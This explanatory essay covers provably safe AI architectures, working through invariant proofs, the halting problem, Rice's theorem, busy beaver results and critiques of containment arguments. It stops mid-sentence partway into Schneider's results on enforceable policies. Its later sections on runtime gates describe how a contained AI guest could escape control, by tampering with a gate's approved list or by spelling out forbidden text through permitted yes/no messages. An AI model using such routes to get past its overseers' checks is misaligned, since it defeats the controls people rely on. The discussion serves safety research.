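# Provably safe AI architectures: is one verifiable design enough?

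## What is a safety proof for a program?

A provably safe AI architecture is a design for an AI system that comes with a mathematical proof that the system will always do certain things or never do others. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove that a program or chip meets an exact statement of what it should do, and have a computer check the proof. By the 1970s computer scientists had a standard way of doing this for ordinary programs. People disagree about whether it can work for advanced AI.

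One argument against provably safe AI starts from the theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether that program is safe. Some writers conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI. Others reply that a builder doesn't need to judge every possible program, since one design with a proof is enough if the builder runs nothing else. Much of this disagreement depends on what "prove", "decide" and "every" mean, as we can show with a machine much simpler than an AI.

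### A lift as states and steps

For the purpose of a proof, a program is a rule that gives a starting state and the possible steps from each state to the next. A state records everything the program keeps track of at one moment. Several steps may be possible from the same state, for example because a user can press different buttons. *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 2025) treats an execution, or one run of a program, as only a sequence of states. A state is reachable if some execution leads to it.

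Suppose a lift controller tracks only whether the door is open or closed and whether the motor is on or off. This gives it four states. The lift starts with the door closed and the motor off.

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must always or never do. Here it is "the motor never runs while the door is open". This is a standard classroom example, and the University of Toronto's *Automated Verification* course sets nearly the same one as an exercise. The specification forbids one of the four states, so the controller meets it if no execution reaches that state.

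Jackson's MIT lecture *State Machine Invariants* (2008) separates safety properties (nothing bad happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). A lift that never moves can satisfy a safety property, but not the liveness property that it eventually comes. A finite sequence of steps that ends badly is enough to prove a safety violation. No finite sequence can prove that the lift will never come, because it could still come later. Jackson advises setting a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property such as "the lift comes within a minute".

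### The proof

The controller has four kinds of step. For each kind, the last column of the table gives the reason the specification still holds after the step if it held before.

| Step | Possible when | Effect | Why the specification still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | door closed, motor off | motor goes on | the door was closed and has not moved |
| Stop | motor on | motor goes off | the motor is off |
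| Open | door closed, motor off | door opens | the motor was off and still is |
| Close | door open | door closes | the door is closed |

The specification holds in the starting state, and all four steps preserve it, so it holds after one step, then after two, and so on for any number of steps. This is proof by induction over steps. Let I(s) mean that condition I holds in state s, and let s₀ be the starting state. If I(s₀) is true, and if I(s) implies I(t) whenever a step leads from s to t, then I is true in every reachable state. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024) calls this the invariant principle. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Lamport calls such a condition an inductive invariant, and uses "invariant" for any condition that is true in every reachable state.

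Every step needs its own check, and it is easy to guard the wrong one. Eclipse's *State/event exclusion invariants*, a documentation page for the modelling language CIF, describes a lift whose motor may turn on only when the door is closed and the emergency button is released. The rule works as the page's example of how to restrict one event, but nothing in the model restricts the door, so it can open after the motor has turned on, while the lift is running. In the table above, the proof would fail at the row for Open.

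Sometimes a specification is true and the method still fails on the first attempt. Suppose the controller checks the door first and starts the motor a moment later, using a flag to remember the result. It now has five steps:

- Check: if the door is closed, raise the flag.
- Start: if the flag is up, turn the motor on.
- Stop: turn the motor off and lower the flag.
- Open: if the flag is down, open the door.
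- Close: close the door.

The specification permits the state with the door open, the motor off and the flag up, but Start leads from it straight to the forbidden state. The controller never reaches the first of these states, but the proof has to show that. The solution is to prove a stronger condition: "if the motor is on, the flag is up, and if the flag is up, the door is closed". This condition implies the specification, and every step preserves it. Check raises the flag only when the door is closed. Start runs only when the flag is up. Stop leaves the motor off and the flag down, so both halves of the condition hold trivially. Open runs only when the flag is down, and Close cannot break either half. Jackson's example of two traffic lights at a roadworks has the same difficulty, since "never both green" is true but not preserved by every step, while "at least one is red" is.

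### What testing leaves out

A test checks one execution. From its starting state, the four-state lift can take either Start or Open, and the only possible next step returns it to the starting state. The number of possible executions therefore doubles every two steps, reaching 2³⁰, more than a billion, after sixty steps. The proof covered all of these and all longer executions with five checks, one for the starting state and one for each of the four rows of the table.

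Only three of the states are reachable, so a tester could visit them all, and for a machine this small that is a proof. This becomes impractical as machines grow, because k parts with N states each have up to Nᵏ states together. In Jackson's example, three parts with ten states each have up to a thousand. Programs called model checkers search every execution automatically, but Lamport notes that for concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, they can do this only for small instances. He also points out that a concurrent program can run correctly for years and then begin to fail often, because a small change to the hardware or to another program has altered the order in which the steps happen.

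Jackson's lecture includes an example of this, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. Its safety depended on a condition much like the lift's: at high power, its rotating turntable must hold the flattener in the beam. An earlier version of the machine enforced the condition in hardware. In the Therac-25, a concurrency bug in the software violated this condition. Six patients received overdoses, and at least three of them died.

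### Finding a proof and checking one

The stronger condition for the lift with a flag took some thought to find but almost none to check, which is typical. According to Lamport, for any condition that is true in every reachable state, some invariant implies it, but writing one down is a skill that comes only with practice.

Abel and colleagues give the example of the 8 puzzle, which has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three frame. The player slides tiles into the gap, trying to put them in order. If the tiles start in order except that 7 and 8 are swapped, the puzzle can't be solved. Failed attempts can't prove this, since a solution might be a few moves further on. The proof is to count the pairs of tiles that are in the wrong order when read row by row. A sideways slide doesn't change the order. A vertical slide moves one tile past exactly two others, which reverses two pairs,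 so the count changes by two or not at all. The count starts at one, so it always stays odd, but the solved puzzle has a count of zero. Few people would think of counting these pairs, but anyone can check the argument in a minute.

A fully written-out proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A proof checker is a small program that tests each step. The checking is mechanical and always finishes, and it makes the author's reputation irrelevant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that mathematicians who use Lean, a proof language that relies on a deliberately small checker, can build on a machine-checked result wherever it appeared.

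### The halting problem

Undecidability is the obstacle to building a machine that judges every program correctly without being given a proof. A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable when one algorithm answers every question in the class correctly and always finishes. For example, questions about whether a given whole number is even form a decidable class. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops when run on a given input, is undecidable because no algorithm answers it for all programs.

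Alan Turing explained a proof of this to the programmer Christopher Strachey in 1953, and Strachey (1965) later published a short version in a letter to a journal. Suppose there is a program T that examines any program R and returns True if R stops and False if it does not. We can then write a program P that runs T on P itself, loops forever if the result is True, and stops if it is False. T is wrong about P either way, so T cannot exist. Strachey's programs take no input, but an algorithm that could handle every program with every input would handle these too, so that algorithm cannot exist either. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) supplied definitions and intermediate steps, and a computer checked the proof.

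The program P, on which T fails, contains T. A different test fails on a different program, and the proof does not produce a single program on which every test fails. P's behavior can still be provable. If T returns False when run on P, then P stops, and the record of P's run proves that it does.

Undecidability is never a property of a single program. Any one program either stops or doesn't, so one of two trivial algorithms, "always answer yes" or "always answer no", is right about it. But knowing which one is right requires a proof.

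### Sound verifiers and complete verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that approves or rejects systems. It is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, even if it rejects some safe ones, and complete if it approves every safe system. In *Soundness and Completeness*, the software engineer Meyer compares a verifier to a bank's fraud department. A bank that declines every card payment is sound because it lets no fraud through, but it would lose its customers. Accepting every payment would make the bank complete, since it would then approve all the legitimate ones.

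Rice's theorem extends the halting result to what programs compute, and it implies that no verifier that always finishes can be both sound and complete for every program. Meyer would generally give up some completeness, because a false alarm does less damage than a missed error, but he notes that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. He also argues that analysing whether programs stop is worthwhile despite undecidability, contrary to a common belief. Existing tools give sound answers for very large classes of programs, particularly when the programmer supplies a quantity that shrinks on every pass through a loop and cannot shrink for ever.

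### Two claims

With these terms it is possible to write down the two claims that people run together when they argue about provably safe AI. The universal-verifier claim is that one verifier judges every possible program correctly:

∃V ∀p [ V finishes on p, and V approves p if and only if p is safe ]

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The one-design claim is that some useful program exists together with a proof that it is safe:

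∃p ∃π [ p is useful, and π is a proof that p is safe ]

The undecidability theorems refute the universal-verifier claim. Its denial is

∀V ∃p [ V never finishes on p, or approves p though p is unsafe, or rejects p though p is safe ]

For each verifier, then, there is at least one program that it gets wrong. Nothing follows about whether that program is useful, or about any other program. To deny the one-design claim, a critic would have to establish something much stronger:

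∀p ∀π [ p is not useful, or π is not a proof that p is safe ]

No universal verifier exists, but a particular program can still have a safety proof, as the lift controller does. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a note from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the same point with an older example: no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

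The one-design claim could still be false for AI. A system meant to do research or run a company has to do far more than a lift to count as useful, and the only way to establish the claim for such a system is to produce the program and the proof. The same note concedes that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresaw, even when no theorem rules out predicting them.

A policy connects the one-design claim to safety in practice: run a program only if it comes with a safety proof that a proof checker has accepted. Under this policy, nobody has to decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The checker tests only whether a list of steps is a valid proof that this program meets its specification, which is decidable. If the rules of proof are sound and the checker applies them correctly, no program that violates the specification will run. Undecidability still limits the policy. Some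 safe programs will never run, because nobody has found a proof for them or because none exists, so the policy's appeal depends on how useful the remaining programs are.

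## Do the undecidability theorems rule out proving one AI system safe?

People who argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of an advanced AI often rely on the halting problem or Rice's theorem. Both concern methods that must judge every program, so neither stops a builder from proving one AI system safe. A different limit does apply to single programs. Whatever axioms a builder uses, some safe programs cannot be proved safe from them.

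### Rice's theorem

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs. The function has no value for any input on which the program runs forever. Programs with very different code can compute the same function, as two methods of long multiplication do.

Let F be a set of such functions, for example all those that never return a forbidden output. Suppose that at least one program computes a function in F and at least one computes a function outside it. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the program's function is in F. If φₚ is the function that program p computes, there is no D such that

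∀p [ D finishes on p, and D answers yes if and only if φₚ is in F ]

The proof shows that anyone who had such a D could solve the halting problem. Consider the empty function, which has no value for any input. A program computes it by running forever whatever the input. Suppose that the empty function is not in F, and let g be a program whose function is in F. To find out whether some program T stops on input I, we write a new program B, which does two things when given an input x:

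1. Run T on I and throw away the result.
2. Run g on x and return the result.

If T stops on I, then B always reaches line 2, so it computes the same function as g, which is in F. If T never stops on I, then B never gets past line 1, so it computes the empty function, which is not in F. D's answer about B therefore shows whether T stops on I. If the empty function is in F, we choose a g whose function is outside F, and the same construction works with the answers reversed. Since no algorithm solves the halting problem, D cannot exist.

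Suppose F contains only multiplication and g is an ordinary multiplication program. Then B multiplies correctly if and only if T stops on I. Someone can write B in a few lines without knowing anything about T, but deciding whether B multiplies correctly can be as hard as any halting question. A programmer who only wanted to multiply two numbers would have no reason to write B.

*Rice's Theorem*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, sketches a proof that doesn't use the halting problem. It relies on the fact that any algorithm that rewrites programs leaves at least one program's function unchanged. With D, we could replace every program whose function is in F with a fixed program whose function is outside F, and vice versa. That would change every program's function, which is impossible.

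The theorem covers what a program computes, but not the form of its code or the way it runs. An algorithm can decide whether a program has fewer than a hundred lines, or whether it stops within five steps, by running it for five steps. This matters to builders because a condition on the code can guarantee something about the behavior. If a program contains no instruction that deletes files, and has no way to acquire one, it will never delete a file. A verifier that approves only such programs always finishes and is sound, but it is not complete, because it also rejects programs that contain the instruction but never reach it.

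Real computers have finite memory, so an algorithm could in principle decide whether any program running on one halts. A machine with N possible states either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever, so the algorithm would only have to count steps. But a computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ states, and analyzing it this way takes a much larger computer, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A single kilobyte allows more than 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

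Greater intelligence would not remove the limit either. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no physical system can compute anything that an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory cannot. If that is right, a superintelligent verifier could be faster than the ones we have but could not decide the halting problem.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

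In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used these theorems to argue that nobody can fully contain an AI far more intelligent than any human. The revised version, published under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, got a lot of press coverage.

They imagine a machine that runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world, and then acts on the result. They also suppose that someone has written down, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable strategy for preventing harm. This is generous to the builder, since a usable definition of harm may be the hardest part to get. The strategy uses two functions:

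- Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D) and lets R run only if the answer is FALSE.

Theorem 1 in both versions is that no algorithm computes Harm for every R and D. To prove it, Alfonseca and colleagues define a program HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, runs T on I, and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. T has no connection to the outside world, so it can't harm anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T stops on I. An algorithm for Harm would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. This is program B above with HarmHumans in place of g.

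The theorem is correct, and it refutes the universal-verifier claim. Applying it to superintelligence requires Assumption 2, which has three parts. R must be able to simulate a universal machine, a program that can run any other program given to it as data. D must include every input such a machine could take. And R's programming language must include HarmHumans. The argument then derives Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable. A 2021 addition explains that this means no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem.

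That explanation is accurate but much weaker than the title. It leaves open whether someone could solve the problem for one well-chosen R. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think restricted programs would be useless for their purpose. They say a superintelligence that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need powerful sensors, the state of the world as its input, and a programming language that can express any algorithm. This may be true, but the case against a single safe design then depends on a judgment about engineering that doesn't follow from Theorem 1.

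Two other steps in the argument are wrong or too broad. Alfonseca and colleagues are wrong that any solution to the harming problem must simulate R on D, since nobody had to run the lift controller to prove it safe. They also describe Rice's theorem too broadly, as covering any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. Having fewer than ten states is such a property, and it can be decided by counting. Fox also objects to their use of the theorem, concluding that it can't settle in general whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, and that deciding such traits is therefore not necessarily impossible. Neither error affects Theorem 1, because its proof uses the halting problem directly.

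In the simplified world of Theorem 1, a sound verifier is easy to write. It rejects every program that contains HarmHumans and every program that could run code from its input. It would reject HaltHarm even when T never stops and HaltHarm is therefore harmless, but HaltHarm is not a useful program to lose. Under Assumption 2, this verifier could not approve a superintelligence, although a system that runs arbitrary programs might still be provably safe if its design limits what those programs can do. In the real world, harm is not a single labeled instruction that a search of the code could find. That makes the specification hard to write, which is a different problem from undecidability.

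### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The obvious reply is that builders don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. A journalist put a version of this to Manuel Alfonseca, suggesting that even if no algorithm can predict what another will do, people might still make an algorithm behave properly in the first place (Motherboard, 2016). Alfonseca believed that nobody could feasibly guarantee the harmlessness of a superintelligent AI, but the article includes no further argument for this.

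CSER published the fuller reply in February 2021. Its researchers wrote that if the argument worked for AI, a similar one would seem to show that all programs are unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is perfectly predictable. Engineers reason successfully about much larger programs every day, and can write them in a way that makes this easier. In response to Assumption 2, the researchers wrote that builders could design an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

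Alfonseca and colleagues quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that a person could in principle carry out any program, yet we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle, since they have reasons for what they do. This is a fair answer to the idea that generality makes behavior completely unpredictable, but it doesn't help much with safety proofs, since nobody has proved that a person is safe.

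Yudkowsky (2006) had made the same reply fifteen years earlier, in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He noted that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can predict whether an arbitrary system multiplies numbers. Engineers nevertheless build chips that multiply reliably, because they deliberately use designs that they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can design one bridge to hold a 30-ton vehicle without being able to tell whether an arbitrary structure would. The engineer can also allow a safety margin, and show that the bridge holds at least 30 tons without knowing the exact load at which it would fail. A sound method of program verification can likewise ignore a great deal of detail.

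*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a LessWrong post, applies the theorem to AI agents that read each other's source code and concludes that no agent can reliably analyze an arbitrary other agent. This conclusion is also limited to arbitrary agents, so an agent that benefits from being understood, or its builder, can still choose code that is easy to analyze.

Yudkowsky did not think that this made AI safe. His reply works only for people who understand their design, and he worried that people would build AI by piling up algorithms that happened to work, without anyone understanding how the whole system did. He compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. The need to understand the design is the reply's main weakness when applied to systems trained on data. Engineers choose the network's general structure, but training sets the numbers inside it, and those numbers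 determine most of what it does. A builder who trains a model first and looks for a proof afterwards gives up much of the bridge engineer's advantage.

Melo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given test of its outputs. They therefore recommend starting from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This method can produce infinitely many systems, all with proofs. One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its raw output could be any number, but a final step clips the output to between 0 and 1, which guarantees a valid probability however the network was trained. This guarantee is limited, since the network's estimate could still be wrong for every picture of a cat.

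They also observe that an ordinary feed-forward neural network, in which data passes through a fixed number of layers, always finishes. If its input has L bits, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so whether one pass ever gives a forbidden output is decidable. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since even 300 bits allow more than 10⁹⁰ inputs. This argument does not cover an agent that runs a network repeatedly and keeps extending its own notes, because such an agent may never finish.

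The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro take the reply furthest. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety*, Omohundro (2015) had argued that people should have a very convincing argument that an advanced system is safe before they deploy it, and that a rigorously correct argument is a mathematical proof. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) describe building advanced AI so that it provably meets human requirements, and call this the only path that guarantees control. They add that people could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. If this worked, it would avoid the problem with trained networks, because the proof would be about the action rather than the network.

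Some newer impossibility results look stronger than Theorem 1. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) shows that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human capability. A variation on Strachey's program illustrates the result. Suppose the system answers every question about programs, but may answer "don't know". We write a program that asks the system whether this same program stops, then loops forever if the answer is "it stops" and stops otherwise. Either definite answer would be false, so a safe system has to answer "don't know", and then the program stops. A person who trusts the system can work out that the program stops, but the system can't give that answer.

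This rules out matching people on every task. A system that does excellent medical research but answers "don't know" to trick questions about itself would not be an AGI by this definition, but it could still be extremely useful. People have similar limits, since anyone can write a program that takes a particular person's prediction of what it will do and then does the opposite.

### The busy beaver problem

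Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated how hard containment would be in practice with a well-known puzzle about Turing machines, which are simple computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. Each machine has a fixed number of internal states and an instruction table. For each combination of state and symbol read, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. With five states and two symbols, the table has ten entries. Each entry has 21 options (two symbols times two directions times five next states, plus the option to stop), so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible machines.

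Some of these machines stop when started on a blank tape, and others run forever. The busy beaver value S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine takes before stopping. No algorithm computes S(n) for every n. If one did, we could decide whether any such machine stops by running it for S(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop.

For any particular n, though, S(n) is a number, and finding it means settling whether each n-state machine stops. By 1983 mathematicians had found the first four values: 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another could run longer before stopping. The mathematician Allen Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870. Alfonseca and colleagues later pointed out that about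 40 five-state machines remained unresolved, and argued that judging a superintelligence must be harder than judging these small machines.

In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor called mxdys released a proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value, written in Coq, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains how the proof works. The proof builds on two years of work by an online project, most of whose contributors had no academic affiliation.

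Many of the 16.7 trillion machines differ only in the names of their states or in table entries they never use. The proof first cuts down the number by starting with an empty table and filling in an entry only when the machine reaches it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

It then applies a series of algorithms called deciders. Each one checks whether a given machine stops, but may end without an answer. The halting theorem rules out a decider that works on every machine, but each of these handles a large family, and the proof also establishes that they are correct. A configuration is the machine's state, its tape and its position on the tape. Nearly all the deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one, includes none in which the machine stops, and can't be left by any step. Such a set is an invariant, so this is the same method that proved the lift safe.

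The deciders failed on 13 machines, each of which needed its own proof. One falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so running it could not have revealed what it does. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq. All 13 were either on a list of 43 unresolved machines that the programmer Georgi Georgiev published in 2003 or among those he said he had solved by hand. Alfonseca and colleagues took their figure of "about 40" from Georgiev's list.

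The result removes their example, but the comparison was already misleading. Knowing whether a machine is the five-state champion requires knowing what all the other five-state machines do, whereas a builder has to know about only one system. In their 2021 version, Alfonseca and colleagues added that undecidability doesn't prevent solving the problem for a given n, and means only that the algorithms must become ever more complex as n grows.

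Six-state machines give less reason for optimism. Listed the same way, there are about 33 billion of them, of which about 1,214 were unresolved when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. One of these, Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly replaces x with 3x/2 if x is even, or (3x − 1)/2 if x is odd. This gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A rough calculation puts the chance of this at about 5 in 10²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, but that doesn't prove the machine runs forever, and the question resembles some notoriously hard problems in number theory. Blanchard and colleagues predicted, partly as a joke about earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6).

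CSER wrote that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. Nobody has shown that Antihydra is unpredictable in principle, but it is extremely hard to analyze, and nobody designed it to be. It turned up in a list of all six-state machines. Builders can avoid such programs when they write the code by hand, but may not be able to when an automatic search chooses the program. This is another reason to decide on the proof method before the design.

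### Yampolskiy's claim of unverifiability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a different argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), which would also apply to a single system. He starts from the fact that a proof is only as trustworthy as whoever or whatever checks it. The checker might have a bug, so someone has to verify the checker, then whatever they used to verify it, and so on without end. Wherever the chain is cut off, the last checker is usually a human, whom nobody can verify. He concludes that we can make a proof more and more likely to be correct but never completely certain, and that this applies to AI as much as to mathematics.

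In a later paper, *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy makes the stronger claim that even if someone could build a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. He quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible. Goertzel suspects such a design would need an impractical amount of computation, and notes that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

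The regress is real, but it applies equally to the lift controller and to Pythagoras' theorem. If it ruled out proving an AI safe, it would rule out proving anything. Yampolskiy accepts something close to this, and ends the 2016 paper by saying that his own argument is also subject to unverifiability and only probably correct. He establishes that "provably safe" can't mean "certainly safe". The practical question is how much somebody has to trust, and the busy beaver proof shows how little that can be. The proof has 27,274 lines and imports another 10,553, but to accept the result, a reader only has to trust Coq, one widely accepted axiom about functions, and a 121-line file that states the theorem and its definitions. The reader can check that file without knowing Coq.

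Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. He quotes the verification researcher Gerwin Klein, who said that if a system can have truly unexpected behavior, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". This is a more serious objection, because people want advanced AI for ideas they would not have had themselves.

But a system can be predictable in the way that matters even if most of its behavior is not. People who lose to a chess program can't predict its moves, yet its programmers can prove that every move will be legal. The rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal. Klein's remark has more force where nobody can say in advance which surprises would be harmful. Yampolskiy raises self-improving software as a further challenge, since each new version would need its own proof.

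### Safe programs that have no proof

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. A single system cannot be undecidable, but it can be safe even if its safety cannot be proved from a given set of axioms.

The standard example uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a list of axioms that are enough to derive almost all of ordinary mathematics. Let Z be a program that goes through every possible proof in ZF and stops if it finds a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Researchers have built such a program as a Turing machine with 748 states. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, Z runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Such a proof would show that ZF is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem,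 a consistent ZF cannot prove its own consistency.

When HaltHarm is given Z, the program that searches for contradictions in ZF, it runs Z and harms people if Z ever stops. If ZF is consistent, HaltHarm is harmless when given Z, but nobody can prove that in ZF. If we add the axiom that ZF is consistent, the proof takes one line. But if the new set of axioms is also consistent, it can't prove that HaltHarm is harmless when given a program that searches for contradictions in the new set. Whether a safe program can be proved safe therefore depends on the axioms, and no usable set of axioms is enough for every safe program.

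The halting problem also shows that, in any system of axioms that never proves anything false, some safe programs have no safety proof. Suppose every safe program had a proof in such a system. To find out whether T stops on I, we could run T on I while searching all possible proofs for one that HaltHarm is safe when given T and I. Either T would stop, or HaltHarm would be safe and we would eventually find the proof. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Unsafe programs can always be proved unsafe, since a record of the harmful execution is a proof.

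It is not clear how small an unprovable program can be. Blanchard and colleagues mention unconfirmed versions of Z with 636 and 432 states. They also report a conjecture by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that ZF is too weak to prove the value of S(20). If he is right, some machine with 20 states runs forever, but ZF cannot prove that it does. Any practical AI program is far larger than that, but size alone doesn't make a program unprovable. For example, a program with a million states can simply count to a million and stop.

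Whether a program can be proved safe depends on how it is written, not only on what it does. The lift controller could be modified to run Z in the background and start the motor with the door open if Z ever stops. If ZF is consistent, the new controller moves the lift exactly as the old one did, so it is just as safe. But its safety can't be proved in ZF, because a proof would again show that ZF is consistent. A builder who runs only programs proved safe in ZF could therefore use only the original controller.

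Tegmark and Omohundro similarly distinguish a world with advanced AI that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to be confident that it is. A builder who wants the second has to look for a design with a proof from the start, because a safe design may have no proof of safety. Sometimes a small change to a design is enough to make it provably safe. If the altered lift controller had a final check that prevented the motor from starting while the door was open, it would be provably safe again, and the proof would not have to involve Z.

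## Can a system that can run any program still be proved safe?

Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine. CSER replied that builders could leave that ability out, though this might mean giving up a lot. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code can already run any program that fits in its memory, and much of its usefulness comes from doing so. But even if a generally capable system does have to be universal, that alone wouldn't rule out a proof that it is safe, as a small example shows.

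### An interpreter with one way out

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs. Suppose that ours runs any guest program written in a general-purpose language, with as much memory as the guest needs, so that it is a universal machine. The guest can affect the outside world in only one way, which is to put a message in a slot. A gate compares the message with A, a fixed list of approved messages. The state consists of the guest's memory, the slot, and a log of every message that has left. There are three kinds of step:

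| Step | Possible when | Effect | Why every message in the log is still on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | the slot is empty | the guest carries out one instruction, which may put a message in the slot | the log has not changed |
| Pass | the slot holds a message on A | the message leaves and enters the log, and the slot empties | the new message is on A |
| Drop | the slot holds a message not on A | the slot empties | the log has not changed |

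The invariant is "every message in the log is on A". It is true at the start, when the log is empty, and all three steps preserve it, so only messages on A ever leave. This holds for every one of the infinitely many possible guests, including malicious ones and ones far smarter than the person who wrote the gate.

The halting theorem still applies to this interpreter. No algorithm can tell, for every guest, whether the guest ever stops. Nor can any algorithm tell, for every guest, whether a particular approved message will ever leave, because a guest could run some program T and send the message only if T stops. The interpreter is fixed, but the answers to these questions depend on the guest. Whether an unapproved message ever leaves does not depend on the guest, so one proof covers every guest.

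Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), prove a more general result. One of their examples is the rule that a program must never write to the first 512 cells of a disk, which hold the code that starts the computer. No algorithm can decide in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever break this rule, since such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. But a monitor running alongside the program can enforce the rule by intervening when the program is about to write to one of those cells. The monitor only has to decide whether the next action is forbidden, which is easy.

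Even Alfonseca and colleagues treat the arbitrary program inside HaltHarm as harmless by itself, because it is isolated from the outside world. Harm requires a connection to the world, and a builder can put a gate on that connection.

The gate has to be the only way out, and the guest must not be able to tamper with it. If a guest's instructions could change the stored copy of A, the guest could add a message to the list and then send it. Schneider states both conditions in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He warns that a system may have many ways of sending a message, some buried deep inside it, and that a rule about sending has to cover them all. The proof about the interpreter does not cover a network connection that its designer forgot to include in the model.

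### When harm depends on the message

A critic can accept all this and still object that the example avoids the hard part. Somebody had to decide that every message on A was harmless, which a person can do for a short list. But people want advanced AI to produce messages that nobody has thought of yet, such as the structure of a new drug or the code of a new program. For these, the gate needs a judge, a procedure that examines each new message and approves or rejects it. Whether a message does harm depends on what people and machines do with it after it leaves.

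If the recipient runs the message as a program, a judge that was right about every message would solve the harming problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues proved undecidable. The gate made it unnecessary to answer undecidable questions about the guest, but the judge would have to answer the same questions about the message.

The judge doesn't have to be right about every message, though. Suppose it has a time limit, and the gate drops any message that the judge has not approved by then. The invariant becomes "the judge approved every message in the log", and the same three checks prove it. Two conditions then guarantee that no harmful message leaves:

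1. ∀m [ if m leaves, the judge approved m ]
2. ∀m [ if the judge approved m, m is harmless ]

The gate's design guarantees the first condition. The second is that the judge is sound. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, since a judge that rejects every difficult message can be sound. For code, the judge could be a proof checker that approves only programs with a proof that they meet a specification. A message to a person is harder to judge, because nobody has defined exactly which sentences lead to harm. Some proposals give the judge a mathematical model of the surroundings and a safe fallback action, but then the guarantee depends on the model. This difficulty would remain even if someone could solve the halting problem.

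Judging messages one at a time is also not enough. Even if the only approved messages are "yes" and "no", the guest can use them as binary code to spell out any text, including instructions for making a weapon. The invariant still holds, since every message is on the list. A judge that examines the whole log with each new message could stop this, for example by allowing only ten messages in total, but ten yes-or-no answers are much less useful than an open conversation. Longer outputs are more useful but give the judge more to check.

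### What a guard can enforce

The gate is a runtime guard, a component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any it cannot approve. Schneider worked out which requirements a guard can enforce if it monitors only the steps of the current run and can only stop the program. Such a guard has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in a different run.

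Let σ be a run, which may be finite or infinite, and let p(σ) mean that the run is acceptable. Schneider shows that any requirement a guard can enforce meets three conditions:

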